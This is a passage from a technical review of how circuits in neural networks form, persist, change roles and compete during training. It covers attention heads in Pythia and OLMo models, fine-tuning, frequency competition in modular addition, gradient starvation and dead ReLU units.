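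If μ is zero, fully developed in-context learning leaves no error to drive the development of the hybrid strategy, so in-context learning stays. This led Singh and colleagues to look for data on which copying would work as well as the hybrid. They made one of the characters in the context identical to the character to be labelled, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although that network's training was too short for in-context learning to disappear completely even with the original data.

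This is the most direct evidence here that persistence depends on the loss, because the researchers changed how good the strategy was relative to its rival and the outcome changed as predicted. It also shows how a head start could decide the winner between equally good strategies, which would make that winner partly self-reinforcing.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues first trained networks only on data that favoured the hybrid strategy, then switched to data that allowed both the hybrid and in-context learning. In-context learning still appeared if they switched early, but not if they switched late. The established hybrid may have blocked in-context learning, but this result is harder to interpret because training on the new data eventually favoured the hybrid anyway. Repeating the experiment with identical images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

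### Competition or a better approximation?

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) supports the picture of two competing circuits. In a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, learning happened mostly along four directions in weight space, three for in-context learning and one for memorised associations. Training only along these four directions produced dynamics similar to those of training all the weights.

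Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found a similar transition in a task with numbers instead of labels. Their models first used a general method, close to ridge regression, and then specialised in the problems they had been trained on. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, and support the explanation with measurements of the models' complexity. Training may therefore replace a simple solution with a more complicated one that has a lower loss.

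*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further and questions whether a separate general solution has to exist. It proposes that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one, much as the first few terms of a long formula can approximate the whole. On this account, the model generalises early because it has not yet finished learning to memorise. If this is right, no competing solution has to displace in-context learning, because further training refines the approximation. The paper reports evidence for the same pattern in transformers, but this doesn't rule out competition in Singh and colleagues' networks, where first-layer heads changed roles.

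### Support depends on the alternatives

Training can replace a circuit, or refine it into something else, even while the circuit still gives the right answers. A loss-supported circuit lasts only as long as training can't reach a solution with a lower overall loss, including any penalty on large weights. Training may take millions of steps to reach such a solution, so a circuit that has lasted for 500,000 steps may already be disappearing.

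All these experiments used small networks and simple tasks, usually with two main strategies. Varma and colleagues expect language models to contain many kinds of circuits that learn at different speeds and contribute to different parts of the task. If so, one circuit's decline may be gradual and hard to notice. In the 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more classes or when some classes were moderately more common than others. This suggests that natural language could delay the fading, because text contains many different words, most of them rare.

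## How circuits change during language-model training

A language model learns many tasks from the same text, and most of them stay useful until training ends. If circuits last only because they are useful, the model should keep its abilities, but the attention heads that implement them could change, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions.

### Heads that swap roles

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model saw about 300 billion tokens, at 2.1 million per step. They ran EAP-IG again at every checkpoint, for four tasks:

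- *Indirect object identification (IOI)*, the choice between *Mary* and *John*.
- *Gendered pronouns*, such as continuing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with *he*.
- *Greater-than*, such as completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- *Subject-verb agreement*, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with *are*.

Most models, whatever their size, learned a given task after a similar amount of text, and the heads needed for the task appeared at about the same time. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a series (*Friday* after *Thursday*), appeared at a similar point. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. These timings are rough because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

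Performance rarely fell once a model had learned a task, but individual heads sometimes lost their roles. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost its role towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 took it over. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady during such changes, but they did not test this.

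A handover may not need a special mechanism. Suppose two heads both add to the score of the right answer and the loss depends only on the total, as in the earlier example with two weights. Their contributions can then shift from one head to the other through noise, or because one head becomes more useful elsewhere. This explains how turnover can leave performance unchanged, but not why head (4,6) lost its role so abruptly.

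### Whether the algorithm stays the same

A model could change its method while its performance stays the same. To check this for IOI, Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the end of training. It largely matched the one in GPT-2 small, except that the heads that lower a name's score acted on the wrong name instead of the right one. The researchers divided the algorithm into three steps: the signal about the repeated name that reaches the S-inhibition heads, the signal from those heads to the name movers, and the final output.

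Each step's score is the effect of ablating the expected heads divided by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the step. For example, if cutting off the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.2, and cutting off the signals from all earlier heads lowered it by 2, the score would be 60%.

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the last step. They did not change sharply when individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the general method lasted. However, the researchers selected the heads again at each checkpoint, keeping those that behaved as expected and helped the model answer, so the scores track roles rather than particular heads. Also, at a score of 50%, other heads account for half the effect, so part of the algorithm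 could change without affecting the result much.

A head's attention pattern can mislead as a test of its role. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found heads at an early Pythia checkpoint that had the expected attention pattern but not the function, and heads at an early OLMo checkpoint that had the function without the pattern. Tigges and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their IOI analysis by also requiring that ablating a head have an effect.

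The study tracked which components belonged to each circuit, using the Jaccard index to compare the circuit with its earlier versions and giving recent checkpoints more weight. Membership was generally more stable in larger models, but the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Some of the change may come from EAP-IG, the method used to find the circuits, which can select different components even when the network has not changed.

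Comparisons with recent checkpoints can also miss slow turnover. If a circuit of 100 components replaces two of them at every checkpoint, its Jaccard index with the previous circuit is always 0.96, but after 50 checkpoints none of the original components may be left. Tigges and colleagues therefore also compared each circuit with the final one. The similarity rose over training but fluctuated frequently.

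### What happens to former induction heads

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared the beginning and end of training in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right position at least 50 times as much as to an average other position.

In the three models, the first set of induction heads overlapped little with the final set, with a Jaccard index of 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMo 1B, the index was low only because more heads joined. The other two models also lost heads, including some of the strongest. OLMoE's two leading induction heads at first attended to the right position 165 and 156 times as much as to other positions. By the end, the first attended to it only 3 times as much, and the second about equally.

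Some of these heads still mattered for induction. Xu set their outputs to zero and measured the model's accuracy on random sequences in which one token recurs and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. In Pythia, zeroing the three heads that later lost the induction pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. By then, all three had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of a text, regardless of what that token is.

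One of OLMoE's formerly strong induction heads had instead become a duplicate-token head, and ablating it still caused a drop of 3.1 points. Induction involves finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, so this head had changed roles within the circuit. Another OLMoE head that had never shown the induction pattern was just as important because it also detected duplicates. Counting only heads with the induction pattern therefore misses part of the circuit and exaggerates how much of it disappears. Xu's study is a single-author preprint, and these ablations cover only two of the three models.

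Attention sinks were the most permanent kind of head. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and every head that became a sink was still one at the final checkpoint. But Xu didn't damage any sinks and resume training, so we can't tell whether they are self-maintaining or just useful.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept their roles throughout training, even when researchers altered the data to strengthen or weaken the heads. The paper suggests that circuits are more rigid in small models, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that circuit membership was more stable in larger ones. Their study followed whole circuits instead of one kind of head, so the effect of model size is still unclear.

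How much a head changes may also depend on its role. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), heads with general roles stayed largely the same, while those specific to particular answers changed the most. The set of answer-specific heads at the final checkpoint had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set at the previous checkpoint. This could be real turnover, or the method may be classifying these heads unreliably.

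### Neurons that outlast heads

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked neurons as well as heads. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. The models had to continue "The key to the cabinet" with *is* and "The keys to the cabinet" with *are*.

By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b handled 99.0% of these sentence pairs correctly. By the end of training, its score had fallen to 94.8%, and its errors came from sentences in which the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as *cabinet* does from *keys*.

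The heads that carried information about the subject's number changed much more than the score did. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 initially brought this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so for the rest of training. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

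Yao and colleagues ranked all MLP neurons by their importance at the subject noun, then counted how many of the top ones were needed to pass two tests. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in activations from the other sentence had to move the preference at least halfway towards the other verb.

Neurons stayed in the circuit more consistently than heads did. In Pythia-1b, the smallest sufficient set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000. All 21 had been in the earlier set, and 18 were still in the set at the end of training. In the median Pythia-410m run, about 85% of the neurons in the smallest set were present at every checkpoint examined from step 8,000 on.

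The head through which these neurons acted also changed during training. To find which head carried a neuron's effect, the researchers altered the neuron while holding one head's input from that position fixed, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Early in training, the neurons in Pythia-1b acted mainly through one of the layer 15 heads. Later, most of them acted through the layer 13 head, which had taken over an existing signal.

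Yao and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the early circuit may act as a scaffold for the later one. If so, parts of a circuit could help their own replacements develop.

Training loss also rose suddenly in two of the Pythia-410m runs, and the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply at the same points. These accidents show that a disturbance can reorganise an established circuit, but not whether a damaged component would recover its role, because nobody chose which weights to disturb or followed the damage to particular components.

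### Why measures of stability disagree

Li and Subramani found an apparent loss of stability in OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They examined eight checkpoints from the main stage of training and two from runs that added a final stage, each with about 51 billion tokens of selected data and a falling learning rate. They included a component in the task circuit only if it appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of examples, a stricter threshold than the 50% in their main experiments.

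Reuse, the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For indirect object identification (IOI), it stayed at 19–26% for the rest of the main training stage and fell to 7% after the final stage.

The IOI circuit's causal importance also changed. With the top 30% of components included, its necessity was 50–70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after the final stage. The circuit may still have existed, because necessity is measured relative to the damage from a random ablation outside the circuit, so it also falls if the model becomes more dependent on components outside the circuit.

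Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the importance of whole layers by skipping one at a time, attention heads and MLP block together, and counting how often the model's most likely next token changed. Their main comparison used five checkpoints from each of five training runs in the Pythia, OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 families.

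The ranking of layers by importance usually changed little from one checkpoint to the next. The median correlation between rankings was 0.906 for neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 for the first and last. But individual layers could change considerably, and the 20% of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5% of the total change. In Pythia-160m, layers 5 and 7 had the smallest effect at step 14,000, but layers 8 and 9 did at the end of training, even though the two full rankings had a correlation of 0.867.

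Skipping a layer can change more predictions later in training because that layer's contribution has grown, even if later layers have not become more sensitive. In six Pythia-160m runs, skipping a layer changed 29% of predictions at step 14,000 and 37% at the end. Over the same period, the typical size of a layer's contribution grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the residual stream. When Tao and colleagues compared disturbances of equal relative size, the average effect was slightly smaller at the end, although the effect of the weakest disturbances had grown.

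These three studies are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose one head in layer 9 initially copies the right name in every IOI sentence. Later, it does so in only half of them, and a second head in layer 9 copies the name in the rest. Reuse falls because neither head now appears in 95% of examples. The circuit's membership also changes because it has gained a head. But the algorithm is the same, and skipping layer 9 does as much damage as before.

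The studies also cover different periods of training. Pythia's entire training run lasted 300 billion tokens, while reuse in OLMo-2-1B was still falling at some point between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Tao and colleagues also studied OLMo-2-1B, but their first checkpoint came about 10% of the way through its main stage, at roughly 400 billion tokens, after most of the fall in reuse.

### Circuits after fine-tuning

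Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It changes which behaviours lower the loss, so researchers can use it to test whether a circuit lasts when the training pressure that originally supported it weakens.

Prakash and colleagues (2024) did an early study of this kind on models with 7 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), fine-tuning strengthened a circuit the model already had for entity tracking, which means following the people or things in a text and what happens to them. According to the same summary, Gupta and Gupta (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to rely more on information in its context also largely reused existing mechanisms.

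*Many Biases, One Circuit* also cites a 2024 study in which Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The fine-tuned model kept an ability from pretraining but bypassed it. At first sight, this looks like a circuit that protects itself, since the ability survived training that discouraged its use.

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning is usually short and uses a low learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by only about 1% in 10,000 steps. An unused circuit could therefore survive almost intact without any self-maintenance.

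The training method can also make circuits more likely to survive. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed Pythia-1.4B while it learned five mathematical tasks. The circuits had a faithfulness above 80% before and during fine-tuning, except for one that started at 77.5%. But the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. They also ran a new circuit search at each stage, so the high scores don't show that the model kept the same circuit throughout.

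Individual neurons may survive less well. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons for each of three tasks in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Only 8.5% to 29% of the selected neurons were the same before and after tuning. Their distribution across layers stayed similar, but this is weak evidence that the circuits survived. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, over 80% of the selected neurons were in the last three layers for every task, so even different circuits would have had similar distributions.

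A better test is to keep the circuit found before fine-tuning and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's performance it can still reproduce. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses this test and argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers. Even if this is right, the reason may only be that reinforcement learning changes the weights less.

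Changing the training data doesn't always remove a circuit's support. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a 124-million-parameter model trained on one collection of web text and then on another. Its five induction heads kept their roles for 8,000 steps after the switch. Both collections presumably contain many repeated phrases, so induction would have lowered the loss throughout.

### A lasting function and lasting parts

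Pythia-160m could still choose the right name after attention head (4,6) stopped acting as a name mover, much as a glider in the Game of Life persists while its cells are replaced. A glider's live cells cause the births of their replacements, but a new name mover may develop because the model would otherwise make mistakes that raise the loss. In that case, the old name mover plays no part in producing its replacement.

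To show that the function is self-maintaining, researchers would have to find that the existing circuit helps to produce the new components. They could resume training from a checkpoint before a handover in two otherwise identical runs, one with the old head disabled and one with it working. If prediction errors alone drive the change, a replacement should develop sooner with the old head disabled, because there is more error to correct. If the old head helps the replacement to develop, disabling it should delay or prevent the replacement.

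Researchers could test Yao and colleagues' scaffold hypothesis in a similar way, by resetting the agreement neurons in Pythia-1b before the layer 13 head takes over. If that head then develops much more slowly, existing parts of the circuit probably help new ones develop.

Even this self-reinforcement would depend on the circuit being useful. Testing the stronger claim, that the function lasts beyond what the loss rewards, requires a training run in which the function stops lowering the loss. During that run, new heads would have to keep taking over from old ones for longer than weight decay would take to remove a circuit that nothing maintained. If the function lasts only because it is useful, the old heads should lose it and no others should take it up.

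## Circuits that reinforce their own growth

When two circuits are equally useful, which one survives may depend on which had a head start. A model with only two paths shows when this happens.

### Two paths to one output

Suppose two paths are trained so that their outputs sum to 1. Each path multiplies an input of 1 by L weights. For simplicity, all the weights in a path have the same value a, so the path's output is u = a^L. The error is e = 1 − u₁ − u₂, and the loss is e²/2.

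The gradient for a weight is proportional to the error and to the product of the other weights in its path. If the steps are small, gradient descent therefore raises a at the rate a^(L − 1) × e, and the output grows as follows:

growth rate of u = L × u^(2 − 2/L) × e

One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

Both paths respond to the same error, so only the factor u^(2 − 2/L) can make the stronger one grow faster. With L = 1, this factor is always 1, so both outputs grow by the same amount. With L = 2, each output grows in proportion to its size, so their ratio stays constant. With L = 3, the stronger path also grows faster relative to its size, and 1/a falls at the rate e in both paths, so 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ stays constant.

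The table shows what happens if the weights start at 0.2 in one path and 0.1 in the other:

| Weights per path | Outputs at the start | Outputs at the end |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| L = 2 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| L = 3 | 0.008 and 0.001 | 0.995 and 0.005 |

With L = 3, the losing path's weights grow only from 0.1 to about 0.167 before the other path has removed nearly all the error.

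A head start matters more when both paths start out weak. If the weights start at 0.101 in one three-weight path and 0.1 in the other, the outputs end at about 0.56 and 0.44. If they start at 0.0101 and 0.01, also a 1% lead, the outputs end at about 0.88 and 0.12. The gap is larger because the paths spend longer growing at unequal rates before the error nears zero.

### How weight decay removes the loser

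Without weight decay, the losing path stays at 0.005 because no error remains to change it. Weight decay shrinks each weight by λa, so with L = 3 a path grows only while e × a is greater than λ. The winning path settles where e × a equals λ. The losing path has the same error but smaller weights, so its e × a is less than λ and it shrinks towards zero.

Weight decay makes the otherwise constant gap 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ grow in proportion to e^(λt), where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With λ = 0.01, the loser's weights fall below 0.01 after about 300 units of time, or 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. From then on, deleting the winner would no longer let the loser recover, because even the full error of 1 would make its weights grow more slowly than decay shrinks them.

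With two-weight paths, however, weight decay shrinks both paths by the same proportion, so the weaker path keeps its share of the output. To eliminate an equal rival, a circuit therefore needs a head start, some weight decay, and growth that depends more steeply on its strength than a two-weight path's growth does.

### From linear networks to attention heads

The growth law comes from the theory of deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear functions between them. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived it for a single path with target s, where the remaining error is s − u. They showed that such a network can learn different parts of the input-output relationship independently if its starting weights have a suitable structure. With two layers of weights, the learning of each part then follows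 an S-shaped curve, and a part that is twice as strong in the data takes about half as long to learn.

These curves were also a reasonable approximation for networks that started from small random weights, including a non-linear one. Each part has its own target and therefore its own error, so a part that is learned early doesn't stop the others from developing. The theory therefore explains why growth accelerates, but not how one path could exclude another, which requires two paths that can correct the same error.

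*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied self-reinforcing paths in gated linear networks, where gates chosen in advance switch parts of the network on or off for each example. The network had to connect many types of input to many types of output. It could use a separate path for each combination or send them all through shared weights, and both solutions fitted the training data perfectly. The shared weights learned faster because they received gradients from more combinations, so the shared solution dominated.

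In a test with images of handwritten digits, 100 types of input and 100 types of output gave 10,000 combinations. When training included about 40% of these, the network did as well on the rest as on those it had seen. This only worked if the initial weights were small. With large ones, the network could fit the data without developing a shared representation. The winner had an advantage because of how often the network used it, so the same kind of solution should win in every run. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies similar theory to ReLU networks, though its title describes a mixture of functions within the same units rather than separate paths.

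An attention head is a closer match to the three-weight model. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analysed linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step. Each head's contribution contains a product of key, query and value weights. When all the weights start small, the head with the largest initial weights grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², which also describes how a weight in the three-weight model grows while the error is close to 1.

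The loss then falls in stages. It drops as one head grows, then plateaus until another head grows large enough to reduce the remaining error. Each plateau occurs near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Some of the other heads may therefore still develop if the first head can't remove all the error.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account in simulations. The first is that adding heads shortens the plateaus, because the strongest heads are then likely to start closer together. The second is that making all parts of the data equally strong removes the later plateaus from linear networks, where differences in the data cause them, but not from linear attention, where differences between heads cause them.

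Their analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks, and the stages become less distinct as the initial weights get larger. The analysis also depends on each head having its own weights for every factor in the product. In a three-layer linear network, the neurons of the second hidden layer share the first layer's weights, so the theory predicts that they will learn the same directions together instead of one neuron pulling ahead. The number of layers in a path is therefore not enough to predict whether its head start will grow.

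### Competition between frequencies

Modular addition is a good test in trained networks because researchers can measure the parts of its solution from the first training step. As in the grokking experiments, each frequency arranges the numbers around a different circle. Random starting weights contain all the frequencies at roughly similar strengths, but most trained networks use only a few.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Each network had a 128-value embedding for each number, followed by an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. After 30,000 steps with strong weight decay, only three to five frequencies typically remained.

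To measure the effect of a head start, they took 10 starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the MLP's initial weights and the training examples. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the starting strength of a single frequency, which survived almost every time when it was much stronger than the others and rarely when it was much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that initial strength itself affected survival.

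The timing also fits the two-path model. The loss gradient on the embedding peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000. From then on, weight decay was the main influence on the frequencies. Without weight decay, all the frequencies remained and the network failed to generalise.

The frequencies cooperate as well as compete. A network restricted to one of its learned frequencies could not do the task, and one restricted to two still had a considerable loss. Ding and colleagues also started a network with a single frequency by setting all the others in the embedding to zero. Some of the others came back, and the network ended up with four. They came back because the first frequency alone left an error that they could reduce.

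A frequency can grow back from zero in the embedding because the embedding is only part of its path. The MLP's weights still had their normal starting strength, so they could pass a gradient back to the embedding. The two-path model does not allow this recovery because it gives every weight in a path the same value, so if one is zero, all are. In a real network, a circuit may look absent in one layer while other layers still contain enough of it for training to rebuild it.

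Whether one frequency wins also depends on which part of the network we look at. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, but all 11 possible frequencies remained across the network as a whole. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that which frequency wins within a neuron depends on its initial strength and on how well its phase (the position of the wave's peaks) in the neuron's incoming weights matches its phase in the outgoing ones.

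The simplified neuron squares its input and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. This gives a product of three factors, which explains why small initial differences grow so quickly. In this analysis, though, the frequencies barely affect one another early in training. The dominant frequency pulls ahead by growing faster and doesn't have to remove the others' error first.

Different runs also produce different networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used addition modulo 31, the logits of networks trained from different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.446. Yet the trigonometric part of each network's output was enough to answer all the unseen pairs correctly. We would expect this if the starting weights help determine the frequencies, although the correlation alone doesn't show that they do. Sparse sets of frequencies aren't specific to MLPs and transformers. *Low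 Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found them in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another.

### Lottery tickets and critical periods

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, is that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on their own from their starting weights. Researchers normally find them by training the full network and removing the connections that matter least.

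Ding and colleagues ran a version of this test with frequencies. They trained a network normally and noted its two strongest frequencies at the end. Then they returned to the original starting embedding, removed all the other frequencies and trained again. The network solved the task with just these two, and its loss fell to about 0.0000001. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, training was less smooth and the network ended with at least three frequencies. The two strongest frequencies from the first run therefore had an advantage at the start, even though any frequency can in principle represent the numbers.

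A winning ticket shows that one part of the network started in a good position, but not that this part reinforced its own growth by keeping other parts from learning. To show that it held the others back, researchers would have to remove the ticket and find that another part takes over, as happens in the two-path model if the winning path is removed early enough.

A *critical period* is a stretch of early training in which a change to the data or the weights has lasting effects that the same change would not have later. The two-path model has one, since the losing path can replace a deleted winning path only during roughly the first 300 units of time. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* suggests another cause of critical periods. As later structures come to depend on an early one, undoing the early structure takes a larger disturbance, much as a growing crystal becomes harder to dissolve.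 The post argues by analogy and reports no experiments, so this is a hypothesis.

Singh and colleagues' experiment, which switched training data early and late, is more direct evidence of a critical period, but it doesn't isolate self-reinforcement.

An early circuit can also help later ones form. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Easing Optimization Paths*, trained a one-layer transformer to add the first five numbers of a sequence modulo 2, then continued training it modulo 4. The model learned to sort its inputs into 16 groups, one for each possible total. A model of the same size trained only modulo 4 did not develop this structure. The order of training again had a lasting effect, but here the first circuit made the second easier to learn instead of preventing it from forming.

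### Gradient starvation

In the two-path model, a strong path grows faster and also removes the error that drives its rival's growth. The second effect can occur without the first and is known as *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

With the usual loss for classification, the error signal from an example is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives to the right answer. If an easy feature already raises that probability to 99.9%, the example provides only 0.1% of the maximum signal for strengthening any other feature, even one that is just as useful.

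*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with a two-layer network of 500 hidden neurons, trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one version of the data, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line just separates them. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, even though this left the boundary very close to some of the points. Training for longer, adding weight decay or switching to Adam did not change this.

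The paper also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's final response to another. The proof covers two features and two classes, in a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. In such a network, a feature's growth doesn't speed up as its weights increase, so starvation does not require accelerating growth.

To test the explanation, the researchers replaced weight decay with a penalty on large logits, which they call spectral decoupling. This stops the easy feature from making the network extremely confident, so some error signal remains for the other feature. The network then learned a curved boundary in the second version of the data too. This is good evidence that the missing error signal had kept the network from learning to use the vertical coordinate.

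Starving weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant feature works equally well on new data. But if that feature is useful only by coincidence in the training set, the network may fail on new examples that it would have handled correctly using the weaker features. Training loss is close to zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### How far the winner maintains itself

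In the two-path model, an established winner recovers from moderate damage. Suppose training without weight decay has brought the winner's three weights close to 1 and left the loser's at 0.167. If we cut the winner's weights to 0.5, it is still the stronger path, and further training restores its output to about 0.992. If we cut them to 0.1, the former loser is stronger, and its output reaches about 0.992 instead. The total output recovers in both cases, but the paths' relative strengths after the damage determine which one produces it.

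Ding and colleagues changed frequencies before training and did not run this test on trained networks. Their experiments show the effect of a head start, but not whether an established frequency would recover. The evidence that circuits reinforce their own growth is therefore stronger than the evidence that they repair themselves.

The winner also doesn't last long once it stops being useful. If the target changes from 1 to 0, its output becomes an error, and the gradient reduces it. Even without weight decay, the output falls to about 0.03 after 25 units of time. An early lead doesn't protect a useless connection either. Odonnat and colleagues saw early updates strengthen attention to numbers that did not count towards the sum, but the model largely ignored them by the end of training.

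An established path can, however, prevent a more efficient one from growing. Suppose the second path produces 2a³ instead of a³, so that it could produce the full output with a sum of squared weights 37% lower. Under weight decay, switching to it would reduce the total loss, including the penalty on weights. But once the first path is established, the second can grow only if its weights are more than half as large as the first's. Below that threshold, the remaining error is too small to offset decay. With two weights per path, there is no threshold, and a more efficient path grows however small its weights are, much as the generalising circuit eventually replaces memorisation in grokking.

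A self-reinforcing circuit maintains itself most clearly when it keeps the error low and so prevents the growth of a circuit that would otherwise replace it. But training still preserves the circuit because it reduces the loss, and it lasts only because no path of steadily decreasing loss leads from the current weights to the better solution.

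## Units that training cannot change

A path stops growing once a competing path has removed the error. Part of a network can also stop changing while the error is still large, because no error signal reaches its weights.

### A dead ReLU unit

Researchers call a ReLU neuron, or unit, dead if it outputs zero for every input it receives. For example, a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −5 (a constant added to the weighted input) is dead if its input x is always between 0 and 1. The sum 2x − 5 then lies between −5 and −3, where ReLU is flat at zero, so the unit's incoming and outgoing weights get no gradient.

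Weight decay usually doesn't revive a dead unit. If decay shrinks the weight and the bias by the same proportion, the unit still needs an input above 2.5 to become active. If decay applies only to the weight, as in many training programs, the threshold rises, and at a weight of 1 the unit needs an input above 5. But decay that applies only to the weight can revive some units. For example, a dead unit with a weight of −10, a bias of 5 and inputs between 1 and 2 becomes active again if decay brings the weight above −5.

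A change in earlier layers can also revive a dead unit. If x reaches 3, the sum is 1 and the gradients return. The dead unit doesn't contribute to this change, because it sends no error signal back to the earlier layers. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), training methods that keep layers from distorting their signals too much slowed or reversed the build-up of inactive units. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites earlier work in which units that were dead from the start recovered only slowly when their inputs had a large offset.

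Exact freezing also depends on the activation function. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With GELU, the slope for the same unit would be about −0.012 at x = 1 and −0.000007 at x = 0. These slopes produce very small gradients, but Adam's rescaling could still move the weights at a normal speed if the gradients were consistent.

### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, treat dead units as one example of an invariant set, a region of weight space that gradient updates cannot leave once they are in it. Their condition for a region M is

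∇L(θ) ∈ T_θM for every θ in M

Here θ is the full list of weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss, and T_θM contains the directions that run along the region at θ. The gradient must be tangent to the region, with no part pointing out of it.

If the region is flat, like a plane in three-dimensional space, every step of gradient descent stays inside it. A step can leave a curved region. For example, a step of 0.1 along the tangent from a point on a circle of radius 1 ends about 1.005 from the centre, just outside the circle. Both regions in the main theorem are flat.

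One part of the theorem covers frozen units, whose incoming weights cannot change because their activation function has zero slope on every input they receive. This adds little to the example above, because the theorem assumes without proof that the unit stays in the flat range, and earlier layers can still push it out.

The other part covers cloned units and holds for any training data. Suppose two hidden units both receive an input of 1, and each has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Together they output 1, but the target is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −1 for both outgoing weights and −0.5 for both incoming ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the outgoing weights to 0.6 and the incoming weights to 1.05, so the units are still identical. A different input or target would also give them equal gradients, so no training example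 can make them differ.

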